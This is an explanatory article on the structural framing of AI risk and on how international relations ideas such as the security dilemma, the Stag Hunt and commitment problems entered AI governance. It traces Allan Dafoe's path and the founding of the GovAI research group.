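# How the structural framing of AI risk brought international relations and political science scholars into AI governance

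## What is the structural framing of AI risk?

The structural framing of AI risk is the view that artificial intelligence can cause serious harm through the incentives and conditions that shape how people build and use it, even when nobody misuses a system and none fails. Two political scientists wrote the best-known statement of this view in 2019. At the time, a small group from their discipline was moving into AI governance, the study of the norms, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. Much of what the group brought came from international relations (IR), the branch of political science that studies war, peace and cooperation between states.

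The structural framing began as an objection to the older division of AI risks into accidents and misuse. Accident risk is the risk of harm from an AI system behaving in ways its makers did not intend. A common example is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and hits something. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda on such failures, attributes some of them to engineers specifying the wrong objective for a machine-learning system. Misuse risk is the risk of harm from people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent, such as by faking a video to disrupt an election or building a drone that finds its own target and explodes. Engineers try to prevent accidents by making systems easier to interpret and less likely to fail in unfamiliar conditions. Governments and laboratories can try to prevent misuse by restricting access to dangerous capabilities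 or reviewing research before it is published.

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an article for the national-security site Lawfare, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) accepted that this division had been useful but argued that it misses a great deal. Remco Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student in political science at Yale. Allan Dafoe, who had earlier studied reputation and honor as motives for war, directed the Oxford group now known as GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI. They argued that both categories draw attention to the last step before a harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. Policy then focuses on that step too, through ethics guidelines for engineers, bans on obviously dangerous products and punishment for culpable individuals. But they thought the chain of causes is often much longer, and that it may be better to intervene earlier in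 it.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated this with the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways helped cause and widen the war. Their timetables interlocked, so a government had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. This left little room for hesitation in a crisis where most states were acting defensively and knew little of each other's plans. Nobody misused the railways, and they worked as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians and political scientists still dispute how much the railways mattered. The case therefore shows what a structural harm would look like, but it is weak evidence that a technology has ever caused a war in this way.

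Structural risk is risk that comes from the incentives and environment in which people build and use AI, so changing one actor's behavior would barely reduce it. People who think in terms of misuse or accidents expect the chance of harm to fall a good deal if a malicious user had had better motives or no access to the system, or if a careless engineer had been more patient or more competent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe start from the assumption that in many situations these changes would hardly affect the chance of harm. They compare the situation to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than to ask what set the snow off.

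The test is clear enough to be useful, but it is hard to apply. The answer depends on who counts as one agent, and a company or government can be treated as a single actor or as thousands of people, depending on the purpose. Analysts also can't rerun a crisis with one participant replaced, so they have to judge what would have happened from knowledge of similar situations.

### How AI changes structure, and how structure changes AI

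One part of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two-part argument is that AI changes decision-makers' situation in a way that pushes even competent and well-meaning ones toward harmful or risky choices.

Their main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. Better collection and processing of data might let one state track another's missiles, submarines and command systems closely enough to destroy them. A state that fears for its forces has a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself. This resembles the security dilemma familiar to IR scholars, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. AI could therefore make war more likely even if no autonomous weapons were used in it. They add that it remains to be seen how plausible the scenario is.

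The article makes a similar argument about cyber operations. Many analysts fear that AI will shift what IR scholars call the offense-defense balance toward attackers. If so, states would feel more pressure to break into each other's networks in advance and to escalate quickly in a crisis. The same reasoning extends beyond security. AI could favor large companies by increasing returns to scale, make it more attractive to replace workers with machines, and erode privacy by making personal data cheaper to collect and sell. In 2019 these were mostly proposed mechanisms, and the article offers little evidence of how large the effects would be.

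In the other direction, existing incentives cause harms that may at first look like accidents. In early 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators initially blamed the car's vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that system off because they worried that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving program.

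The story explains the motives persuasively, but it fits poorly with the one-agent test. A single engineer who insisted on leaving the brake on might have saved that life, and the authors concede that more or better engineers might have helped. The structural claim therefore has to be about the general level of risk, meaning that other people under the same career and market pressures, at Uber or elsewhere, would tend to make similar trade-offs. That is plausible, but a single crash isn't enough evidence to establish it.

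Other writers have since applied the argument to AI developers as a group. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) draws on three earlier technological disasters to argue that AI organizations may drift toward failure without negligence or malice. On this view, a company can complete every safety process it has and still drift, because the drift happens inside those processes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected judgments from 272 experts, who rated competitive dynamics among the most severe risks and named race pressures and first-mover advantages as enabling the worst harms. These judgments are evidence of what informed people believe about the incentives, but they don't measure the incentives' effects.

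Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can respond to bad incentives by making rules and assigning liability. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the usual obstacle is that regulators lack money and competence. No overarching authority exists to do this between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and their machine speed put it at an operational disadvantage. A government in that position may know that the weapons are prone to accidents and deploy them anyway. Better engineering would lower the danger somewhat, but it would not remove the reason for deploying them.

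### The call for social scientists

If this diagnosis is right, the people working on AI policy in 2019 lacked some of the expertise they needed. Those worried about misuse turned to experts on biotechnology and other dual-use technologies (those with both peaceful and harmful applications), and those worried about accidents to machine-learning scientists and engineers. Many initiatives also included ethicists. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add social scientists and historians, because many of them spend their careers studying how wars, segregation or climate change can come about "without anyone necessarily wanting or intending them to."

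The two men making this appeal, both political scientists already working on AI, aimed it at scholars as much as at the policy world. More demand for social scientists would achieve little unless more of them worked on AI, and outside economics, with few exceptions, they had been slow to pay attention to it. The two expected newcomers to need close collaboration with technical experts, since working out a system's strategic consequences requires understanding its properties.

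They also called for more thought about international norms and institutions. They said these would require states to share a definition of the problem and agree on limits, with technical means to monitor compliance and political means to punish violations. Even this might not be enough. They cited as precedents the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defenses during the Cold War, and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They thought such cooperation becomes possible when leaders realize that a structural risk threatens all of them, so that even rivals can gain from reducing it.

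### Superintelligence and the combustion engine

The 2019 article says little about what kind of technology AI will be. Dafoe (2020) took up that question in *AI Governance*, an essay addressed mainly to longtermists, people who give great weight to humanity's long-run future. Many of them had come to the subject through what he called the superintelligence perspective, which centers on the danger that humans lose control of an AI agent whose cognitive abilities vastly exceed their own. This perspective is most illuminating if progress is sudden, for instance because an AI system rapidly improves itself.

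Dafoe also described two other perspectives. In the ecology perspective, the world contains a diverse population of AI systems rather than a single dominant agent. Some of these systems are like agents and others are more like services or corporations, and together or in collaboration with people they can do strategically important things that humans could not otherwise do. In the other perspective, AI is a general-purpose technology that changes most sectors of an economy, as steam power, electricity and computers did. Dafoe had already described AI this way in a set of slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (2019). In this perspective even mundane AI matters, because cheaper surveillance or better sensors can shift military power, weaken workers or undermine nuclear stability. He thought this perspective was the closest to that of most economists and policy analysts.

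He then matched these perspectives to kinds of risk. Many analyses of AI, including many from the superintelligence perspective, consider risks from accident and misuse. The ecology perspective and especially the general-purpose one make structural risks easier to see. He gave the example of the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombers and climate change. It is hard to blame any of these on one person's negligence or malice, or to find a moment just before the harm when somebody could have stepped in. The effects of such a technology are diffuse and slow to appear, which makes them difficult to foresee or bargain over, and existing institutions often manage the disruption badly.

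The choice of perspective affects where effort should go. Someone who expects superintelligence soon, through rapid self-improvement, should focus on helping the few groups likely to build it do so safely. Someone who thinks mainly of a general-purpose technology may believe the total risk is comparably high, but will see it as spread over many more scenarios. Existing social systems then matter more to the outcome, and so does collaboration with social scientists and policymakers. This argument strengthened the 2019 appeal by giving people worried about extinction a reason to care what scholars of war or markets know.

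Dafoe called the perspectives compatible and wanted a broad portfolio of research. He also argued that structural changes can be risk factors for existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He compared them to smoking as a risk factor for cancer, where a policy against smoking can do more good than spending on chemotherapy. The perspectives correspond only loosely to kinds of risk. For example, Dafoe's essay describes developers of superintelligence who cut corners on safety because they believe they are in a winner-take-all race. This is a structural risk by the one-agent test, but it clearly belongs to the superintelligence perspective.

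Dafoe later kept the idea but changed the scheme around it. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2022), the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, treats AI as a general-purpose technology, an information technology and an intelligence technology, and no longer has a separate ecology perspective. It also repeats the 2020 essay's broader point that a race puts pressure on safety, because pursuing safety slows competitors down, and puts the same pressure on anything else of value that reduces competitive advantage, such as privacy, equality or sustainability. Dafoe called this value erosion and presented it as a wider form of the structural risk in the Lawfare article.

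### A class of risks, or a way of looking at all of them?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe mostly wrote of a structural "perspective" that should complement the accident and misuse perspectives. By the end of the article, they also wrote of "structural risks", as if these were a separate set of dangers. Readers took up both usages. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), published a few months later, limited the accident category to technical failures and the misuse category to direct misapplication. It used "structural risks" for AI's broader impact on society and its institutions, which made them a third category for whatever didn't fit the first two.

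Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, tried to undo this. They wrote that structure is first of all a perspective one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse. It therefore makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural, though one can ask how important structural causes are to a given risk, or how far changing people's incentives would reduce it. They allowed that two groups of cases stand out from this perspective. The first is AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash, or companies gradually handing over control to AI systems because competition leaves them no alternative. The second is risks that hardly look like AI risks but that AI makes worse, such as a nuclear war caused by better tracking of submarines. The two groups correspond to the two directions of the 2019 argument, and both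 overlap with accidents and misuse.

One of the post's two authors came to doubt that the vocabulary was worth having, and told a critic in the comments that the scheme mostly adds confusing abstraction. This author argued that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often all three together, and that the important thing is to keep all of them in mind. One could sort cases by which cause is "mostly" responsible, the author wrote, but it is unclear what "mostly" would mean.

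Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, claimed instead that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, expects reckless deployment by people who ought to know better. He argued that calling the result an accident excuses them, and that calling it misuse suggests villains who wanted the catastrophe, when most people are just selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone for a large personal benefit. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that the words have the opposite connotations. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds as though no particular person or organization was at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point but maintained that "structural" is often the more accurate description. The disagreement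 is partly about words and partly about whether explaining behavior by incentives excuses the people who respond to them. The one-agent test doesn't imply that it does, since an engineer can be to blame for a decision that most others in the same job would also have made.

Since 2024 several writers have tried to define the term. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, traces structural risks to interactions within the system around an AI, such as the rules that shape each actor's incentives. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, calls them a distinct category and divides them into three types. In the first, a social structure comes before the AI hazard, as when a race leads a company to release an untested model. In the second, the AI system comes first, as when recommendation algorithms change what a public believes. The third consists of feedback loops between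 the two. Kilian's types help trace causes, but his definition covers incentives, chains of events and imbalances of power across society, and he also holds that structural forces underlie most accidents and misuse. This breadth makes it difficult to distinguish his category from a perspective on AI risk.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-authored, gives a narrower definition. It defines structural risks as harms that arise from the interaction of several people, organizations or AI systems, and that no change to just one person's behavior, one system's alignment (roughly, whether it pursues what its developers intend) or one system's safety controls would have prevented. This definition applies the 2019 test to AI systems as well as people. It is also stricter, because Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked whether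 the level of risk would fall, while Shah and colleagues ask whether the harm would have been prevented. The Uber crash apparently falls outside this definition, since an engineer could have prevented it by leaving the brake on. Shah and colleagues list structural risks beside misuse, misalignment and mistakes, but add that the four areas overlap, leave gaps and are "not a categorization".

Usage in 2026 is still mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a similar third group after misuse and malfunctions but calls it "systemic risks", meaning those that arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (2026) uses "structural risk" for the characteristic failings of an institutional order, such as market failure where market logic prevails. Whether structural risk has already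 caused harm can depend on the definition. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) uses the term for the large-scale replacement of human operators by AI agents and describes this risk as mostly theoretical so far. Under a broader definition that includes every accident to which bad incentives contributed, structural risk has been causing deaths since at least 2018.

The structural framing also determines who is responsible for addressing a risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside inspection of the leading AI companies, does not design its list of risks around structural ones. Shah and colleagues also put structural risks out of scope, explaining that each tends to need its own approach and that an AI developer is badly placed to provide it, because the remedy is often a new norm or institution.

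## Why did scholars of war and institutions recognize their own subject in it?

International relations scholars had spent decades studying harms that nobody intends before anyone asked them about AI. A standard problem in their field is how two governments that both want peace can end up at war. They already had theories to explain why, in many arms races and crises, the danger would hardly shrink if one participant had better motives or more skill.

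A reading list from the year before the Lawfare article shows how closely AI risk matched what IR scholars already studied. Zwetsloot (2018) compiled *Syllabus: Artificial Intelligence and International Security* after running a two-week research camp at Yale. He meant it for newcomers to both fields, AI people curious about IR, and IR scholars who wanted to work on AI. Its theory readings cover bargaining, verification, communication between rivals, deterrence, the offense-defense balance, and norms and institutions. Zwetsloot warned that almost none of them mention AI, but he thought them highly relevant, at least for anyone who believes that gaining AI's benefits and avoiding its catastrophic risks will require international cooperation. He suggested that readers stop occasionally and imagine how each problem would look if the states were cooperating or fighting over AI. An IR scholar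 had probably read much of the theory already and mainly lacked the technical background.

### Anarchy and the security dilemma

Much of this theory starts from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could enforce agreements between them. Long periods of order are still possible under anarchy. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argued that anarchy can keep even contented states from reaching a goal they share, because a state that cooperates may face disaster if the others don't.

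He illustrated this with the Stag Hunt, a story from Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag and eat well if everyone stays at his post. If one man runs after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but each will stay only if he expects the rest to stay. He may worry that another man has misunderstood the plan, can't resist a rabbit, or distrusts somebody else. Saying so makes things worse, since the others then have a reason to doubt him too.

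Officials sometimes reason in much the same way. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both countries built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. The memorandum's author favored building and never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

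Jervis thought states face difficulties that the hunters don't. Leaders can't bind their successors, so a state that is content today may not be in ten years. States also try to control supplies and buffer zones beyond their borders, which alarms their neighbors. And they face the security dilemma. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but measures that protect one state often threaten others. Britain before the First World War needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid Germany's trade and cut off its colonies, whatever the British intended.

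For AI, the corresponding question is whether a state can improve its surveillance or cyber capabilities for its own protection without giving rivals reason to fear an attack. Jervis argued that the security dilemma is milder when defense has the advantage over offense and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones, and that technology and geography influence both conditions. A scholar trained on this article could therefore treat AI as another technology that might affect them.

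### Two developers and a choice between care and haste

The Stag Hunt applies easily to two AI developers who each choose whether to be careful or hasty. Suppose one developer's payoffs are as follows, and the other's are symmetric.

| | The other is careful | The other is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 1 |
| Hasty | 3 | 2 |

Both developers like mutual care best, but each has to choose without knowing what the other will do. If a developer thinks the other will be careful with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* from care and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from haste. Care is the better choice only if 1 + 3*p* > 2 + *p*, or *p* > 1/2.

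If being the only careful developer is worth 0 instead of 1, the expected value of care falls to 4*p*, which exceeds the 2 + *p* expected from haste only if *p* is above 2/3. A developer that is 60 percent confident its rival will be careful would therefore be careful in the first case and hasty in the second. It is no greedier or less responsible, and its opinion of the rival is the same, but it has more to lose if it is wrong.

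Jervis considered this fear of being exploited the strongest force behind the security dilemma. His example was the American debate over a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought catastrophe would be almost certain if the Soviets got the bomb first. In effect, they disagreed about the payoff for being careful alone.

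The situation becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma if being the only hasty developer yields 5, more than the 4 from mutual care. The expected payoff is then 2 + 3*p* for haste and 1 + 3*p* for care, so haste is better by 1 whatever the other developer does. Both choose haste and get 2, although both could have had 4. Jervis pointed out that cooperation becomes possible again if the players expect to keep meeting indefinitely, and that each would willingly give up the power to cheat if the others did too.

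The two games give different results on the one-agent test. In the Stag Hunt, a developer that could prove it would be careful would give its rival a good reason to be careful too, so one actor might remove much of the danger. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rival would learn from the same proof only that haste will earn it 5. Reassurance can solve the first problem, but the second requires someone to change the payoffs, for example by punishing haste. The numbers here are invented, and formal models of AI races add many complications, but the example still shows that fear can produce a structural risk without malice, even among developers who all want the same outcome.

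Dafoe made a similar point about states in a podcast interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world...* (Wiblin and Harris 2018). A government that doesn't consider AI strategic still has to worry if it thinks a rival does, because that belief will affect the risks that rival takes. Journalists around the world had repeated Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. According to Dafoe, Putin seems to have said this off the cuff while talking to students about their science projects, and he also said Russia would share its AI with the world. Dafoe concluded that people should be careful about announcing an arms race, since talk of one makes it more likely.

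### Why bargains fail

Fear and mistrust explain why states arm, but they don't fully explain why states fight. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, started from the fact that war destroys lives and wealth on both sides. Two governments that foresee these losses should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Kenneth Waltz had written that war occurs under anarchy "because there is nothing to prevent it". Fearon replied that this doesn't explain why governments would choose such a destructive way to settle a dispute. He objected to the security dilemma on the same grounds, because even if one state's arms frighten another into attacking, that doesn't explain why the two didn't negotiate first.

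Fearon found two convincing explanations for why rational states go to war. One is that leaders have private information about their own strength and willingness to fight, and they have reason to bluff for a better deal, so talking may not settle who would win. The same could happen between states with secret AI programs, each of which might exaggerate its progress to deter a rival or hide it to avoid provoking one.

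The other answer is a commitment problem, in which a bargain would benefit both sides but fails because one of them could not be trusted to keep it later. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, used a simple bargaining model that helps show how this works. Two states divide territory worth 1. State A would win a war with probability *p*, the winner would take everything, and the fighting would destroy a fraction *d* of the territory's value. A can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from war and B can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These add up to 1 − *d*, so peace leaves an extra *d* to share. If A has a 60 percent chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the value, A expects 0.48 and B expects 0.32. Both would prefer any division that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68 to war.

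Peace is harder to keep when the balance of power is about to shift. Suppose that the territory is worth 1 a year for four years, that a war would settle its ownership permanently, and that a new technology will raise A's chance of winning to 90 percent after the first year. Both sides would prefer a deal that gave B 0.4 every year to an immediate war, because B would get 1.6 over the four years instead of 1.28, and A would get 2.4 instead of 1.92. But from the second year on, A could expect 0.72 a year from war, which is more than the 0.6 it gets under the deal. B could expect only 0.08 a year from war, so A would have no reason to leave it more than that. Even if A gave up the entire territory in the first year to keep the peace, B would end up with 1.24, slightly less than the 1.28 it expects from fighting at once. B therefore attacks, although neither side has misjudged anything and both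 would have done better under the original deal.

A smaller shift need not lead to war. If the technology raised A's chance only to 70 percent, A could keep the peace by giving B a little over half the territory in the first year. Powell found that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of commitment problem, including preventive wars against a rising rival and preemptive attacks by states that gain from striking first.

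This part of the theory bears most directly on advanced AI. Dafoe wrote in his 2020 essay that technology can cause power transitions, which create commitment problems that can lead to war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and claims that both of Fearon's mechanisms, especially commitment problems, create a significant risk of preemptive war before one state develops superintelligence. The theory makes this fear coherent but can't establish how likely such a war is, which depends on how large and sudden the advantage would be, whether rivals would see it coming, and whether they could stop it by force.

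### Verification and regimes

A commitment is easier to trust if the other side can check it. Zwetsloot's notes explain that states often don't reach an agreement if nobody can observe compliance. Even where monitoring is technically possible, its costs can prevent cooperation or gradually weaken it. For AI, this raises the question of what an inspector would look for.

Dafoe approached AI risk through the history of nuclear weapons. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, identified the inherently dangerous steps in nuclear production, which a country would hardly take unless it was thinking about a bomb. An international authority could concentrate on controlling the sites where those steps took place. Dangerous work on AI can't be separated as cleanly from safe work, because people can often redeploy a powerful system built for one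 task to do another, dangerous one. AI is also worth far more to the economy than nuclear energy ever was, so states and companies have stronger reasons to develop it. Dafoe therefore denied that work on AI was just a continuation of work on nuclear weapons. He also largely blamed Stalin and the Soviet Union for the failure of the 1946 effort, so he didn't think it proved much about whether binding international control can work.

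Cooperation also needs some lasting form. Zwetsloot distinguished informal cooperation, which often works through norms, from formal cooperation through treaties and institutions. When enough of these interlock, scholars tend to call them an international regime. Scholars have written extensively about when each form appears and which circumstances call for it. In slides titled *Governing the AI Revolution*, Dafoe described AI governance as the problem of devising such norms and institutions globally, a problem that scholars of regimes already knew from other subjects.

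The structural framing also raised a familiar dispute in IR between realists, who emphasize power and insecurity, and neoliberals, who are more hopeful about what institutions can achieve. In *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation*, Jervis argued that the two schools disagree mostly about how much conflict is unnecessary, given that states seek security, rather than about how much conflict exists. Scholars from these schools could agree that AI poses a structural problem and still disagree about whether a treaty would help much.

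### Starting from the AI of 2017

Dafoe encouraged newcomers to use these connections. He told Wiblin and Harris that political scientists could present AI as a problem of dual-use technology, of governing emerging technologies or of industrial policy, or could study historical cases of cooperation. Few professors were researching transformative AI, meaning AI that could radically disrupt wealth, power or world order. But he thought many would be sympathetic to a student whose proposal fitted "an existing scholarly vocabulary". He had been impressed by how many sympathetic supervisors he could find at Oxford and Yale.

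Dafoe followed this advice himself. The abstract for his talk *Governing the AI Revolution*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), covers what conflicts and cooperation problems the main actors will face and how they could avoid an international arms race. In October 2018 he presented his research agenda to the IR colloquium at Oxford. He was trying to build a field, so these talks show how he presented the subject to other scholars but are little evidence of how many took it up.

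The vocabulary would have been less useful if newcomers had first had to believe in superintelligence. Dafoe argued that they didn't. He asked listeners to imagine that researchers stopped improving AI algorithms and that Moore's law, the long trend toward cheaper computing, came to a halt, while people went on collecting data and building sensors and computers. He still saw four extreme risks to the social and international order that could come from what he called "2017 AI":

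- Applying AI across industry could displace many workers and greatly increase unemployment and inequality.
- A few companies could come to dominate AI services worldwide, because more customers provide more data, which improves the product and attracts more customers. Governments might then abandon free trade and build up national champions.
- States could identify and track individuals through cameras and other sensors. Armed robots could also take away a protection that citizens have had against dictators, which is that soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on them.
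- Better sensors and image analysis could expose missile submarines and mobile launchers, while hypersonic missiles leave leaders less time to decide whether to retaliate.

Dafoe presented these as plausible dangers, not forecasts. The list still made the subject much easier to enter, because economists, scholars of authoritarian rule and nuclear strategists could each find a question on it that they already knew how to study. He even told some listeners that they might do better to specialize in one of these areas than in AI itself, and wait for AI to become relevant to it. To people who dismissed more advanced AI as decades away, he argued that a risk this large deserves some research as long as nobody can confidently rule it out.

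The older theories did not fit AI in every respect. Zwetsloot noted that theories of arms races usually assume that weapons use up money a country would rather spend on other things. Investment in AI may earn commercial returns and leave a country with more to spend. His syllabus concentrated on arms control and arms races, and had much less on domestic politics, economic competition or long-term international governance.

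### Can a society refuse a technology?

Dafoe was interested in how competition and technology relate before he worked on AI. He began a doctoral program in science and technology studies at Cornell, hoping to study AI and humanity. Scholars there mostly took a constructivist approach, which explains technologies by the beliefs and decisions of the people who make and use them. He wrote his master's thesis on technological determinism, a family of views that give technology more independent influence over society. He then moved to political science, where he studied war and peace between great powers.

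Dafoe restated his position in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, the careers organization that also ran the earlier interview. Historians who reject determinism often say that technology only opens a door and doesn't force anyone through it. Dafoe agreed, but added that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". People may live as they choose for a while, but eventually their way of life needs resources, and it may have to survive a neighbor who has adopted something more effective. They can then adopt it too or lose ground. Governments and companies usually feel this pressure in advance, because they try to imagine what would happen to them if they fell behind.

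His main case is Japan. In Dafoe's telling, the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for more than two centuries, gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the Japanese had lost the technology. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived to open Japan to trade, with steamships that could move against the wind without sails. He demonstrated his cannon, gave the Japanese white flags to raise if they wanted a bombardment to stop, and promised to return with more ships. About fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration of 1868, when a new government under the emperor set out to modernize the country and sent people abroad to learn Western industry. Japan could refuse firearms for as long as stronger powers left it alone. Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, added that the sea had probably given it more time than a country on the Asian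 steppe would have had.

The usual objection is that this view understates human choice. Dotson (2015) wrote that scholars of science and technology widely recognize an antidemocratic slant in technological determinism, and that they had recently returned to asking how people come to believe that certain technologies are unavoidable. Critics of AI companies similarly say that treating artificial general intelligence as inevitable deprives citizens of a say in it. A determinist can also excuse decision-makers too easily, since anyone can claim that competition left them no alternative.

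Dafoe answered that people who want to change history need to know where their efforts will last and where competition will undo them. He also thought the two sides had been looking at different scales. Scholars who study the daily work of inventors tend to find choices and accidents, while those who compare centuries tend to find trends that no individual controlled. Wiblin objected that Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbors, hardly sets its housing policy out of fear of invasion. Dafoe conceded that military competition has declined a lot, but he thought fear of losing ground to an adversary still influences domestic politics. He also acknowledged that the evidence is hard to interpret, because when people have absorbed the pressure to compete, a critic can equally well attribute their behavior to capitalist or military ideology.

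Japan avoids that difficulty because the pressure plainly came from outside, but Dafoe chose the case for this reason and said that few others are as clear. It is good evidence that a society acting alone may be unable to refuse a military technology forever, but much weaker evidence about what states could refuse together, since nobody in 1853 was offering Japan a treaty to limit steamships and cannon. The argument depends on anarchy as much as on technology, because if states could reliably enforce limits on one another, a country that turned down a dangerous technology would have less to fear from those that wanted it.

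## How did a Yale research group become GovAI?

Before political scientists took up the subject, the first people to write about a race to build AI were mostly interested in superintelligence. Several of them worked at or with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2009, Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong presented a short paper on arms control and sudden leaps in AI. In 2013, they and Bostrom released *Racing to the Precipice*, a model of competing teams that can improve their odds of winning by skimping on safety. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom added that rival teams would be unable to share what they learned about controlling AI.

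None of the three was a political scientist. Brian Tomasik, then at the Foundational Research Institute, a small group concerned with reducing future suffering, thought the subject needed help from IR. In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, Tomasik (2013) expected governments to eventually take over the development of advanced AI, or at least to work closely with a company such as Google. He feared that hostility between countries would make them more willing to use AI as a weapon and to take risks in building it. His list of things that might help included better verification, stronger treaties and international institutions, and better game theory and IR scholarship on what causes arms races and how to avert them. He revised the note until February 2016, so he may have added the request for scholarship after 2013, but no later than the year the Yale group began.

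The scholarship Tomasik had looked at wasn't encouraging. He quoted Ted Greenwood's 1986 judgment that no arms control agreement had held back a technology that the United States both wanted and was able to pursue. A friend also warned him that publicizing the idea of an AI arms race might lead governments to start one earlier. Tomasik thought this risk was small, because the basic idea was already in popular films and governments with decades to think about it would be less likely to panic. But he suspected that technical research on AI safety was worth more than international cooperation, which he recommended mainly to donors who didn't want to fund that research. His note is evidence that at least one person worried about superintelligence wanted help from IR early on. There is no sign that it led anyone into AI governance, and Dafoe didn't mention it when he explained how he came to the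 subject.

### Dafoe's route to AI

Dafoe was interested in AI well before he studied war. He told Wiblin and Harris that he had followed Garry Kasparov's chess matches against the computer Deep Blue, and that a graph in Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* had made a strong impression on him as an undergraduate. The graph projected the growth of computing power and marked when it would match the brains of various animals, a human brain, and all human brains together. Dafoe considered the comparison with brains hugely problematic, but the trend persuaded him that very powerful computers would arrive within a hundred years. He thought Kurzweil was too utopian about how society would handle them, and looked for a way to study that question himself.

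When Allan Dafoe left science and technology studies for political science, he still planned to work on AI, perhaps on its effects on labor. Then great-power politics "distracted" him, as he put it. He enjoyed strategic subjects, and this one also touched on threats to humanity's survival, which already interested him although he didn't yet have a term for them. According to the Oxford Martin School's short profile *Allan Dafoe*, as a professor at Yale he studied the causes of the liberal peace, the tendency of liberal states not to fight one another.

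Dafoe planned to return to AI once he had tenure. In the meantime he often talked about it with friends, and told them not to worry because machines still couldn't beat people at Go. The game has two players, clear rules and no hidden information. If machines couldn't master even that, he reasoned, it would be some time before they were leading countries or making better investments than people. In 2016 the AI company DeepMind revealed AlphaGo, which could beat the best human players. Dafoe decided he couldn't wait for tenure, so he contacted Bostrom at FHI, and they began to work together.

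Dafoe told this story in an interview published two years later, partly for listeners considering a career change, and people often remember turning points as sharper than they were. But the dates fit, and his earlier studies at Cornell support his claim that he had long been interested in AI. He wanted to work on AI before he had any training in IR, so his interest did not come from noticing that AI resembled his research on war.

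Other social scientists were slower. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in 2017, several people remarked that AI strategy, as they then called AI governance, was about where AI safety had been in 2015. AI safety was so marginal then that, according to a story Dafoe repeated, a doctoral student and supervisor learned of each other's interest only when they met at a conference on the subject. Dafoe explained the delay by saying that AI researchers were closer to the technology and so saw the problem before social scientists and policymakers did.

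### The Yale and Oxford groups

GovAI traces its history to two earlier groups, the Global Politics of AI Research Group at Yale, which started in 2016, and the Governance of AI Program at Oxford, which started in 2017. The work at the two universities overlapped. Dafoe taught a seminar on the subject at Yale, and Zwetsloot's two-week research camp took place there in May 2018, when the Oxford group already had its own staff.

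Ben Garfinkel, who now runs GovAI, was a founding member of the Yale group. He studied physics, mathematics and philosophy at Yale, according to GovAI (2026), and later took a doctorate in IR at Oxford. Like Dafoe, he seems to have become interested in AI before he trained in IR. The Yale group was thus at least partly a place where students could become IR scholars because they cared about AI, rather than one that persuaded existing IR scholars to care about AI.

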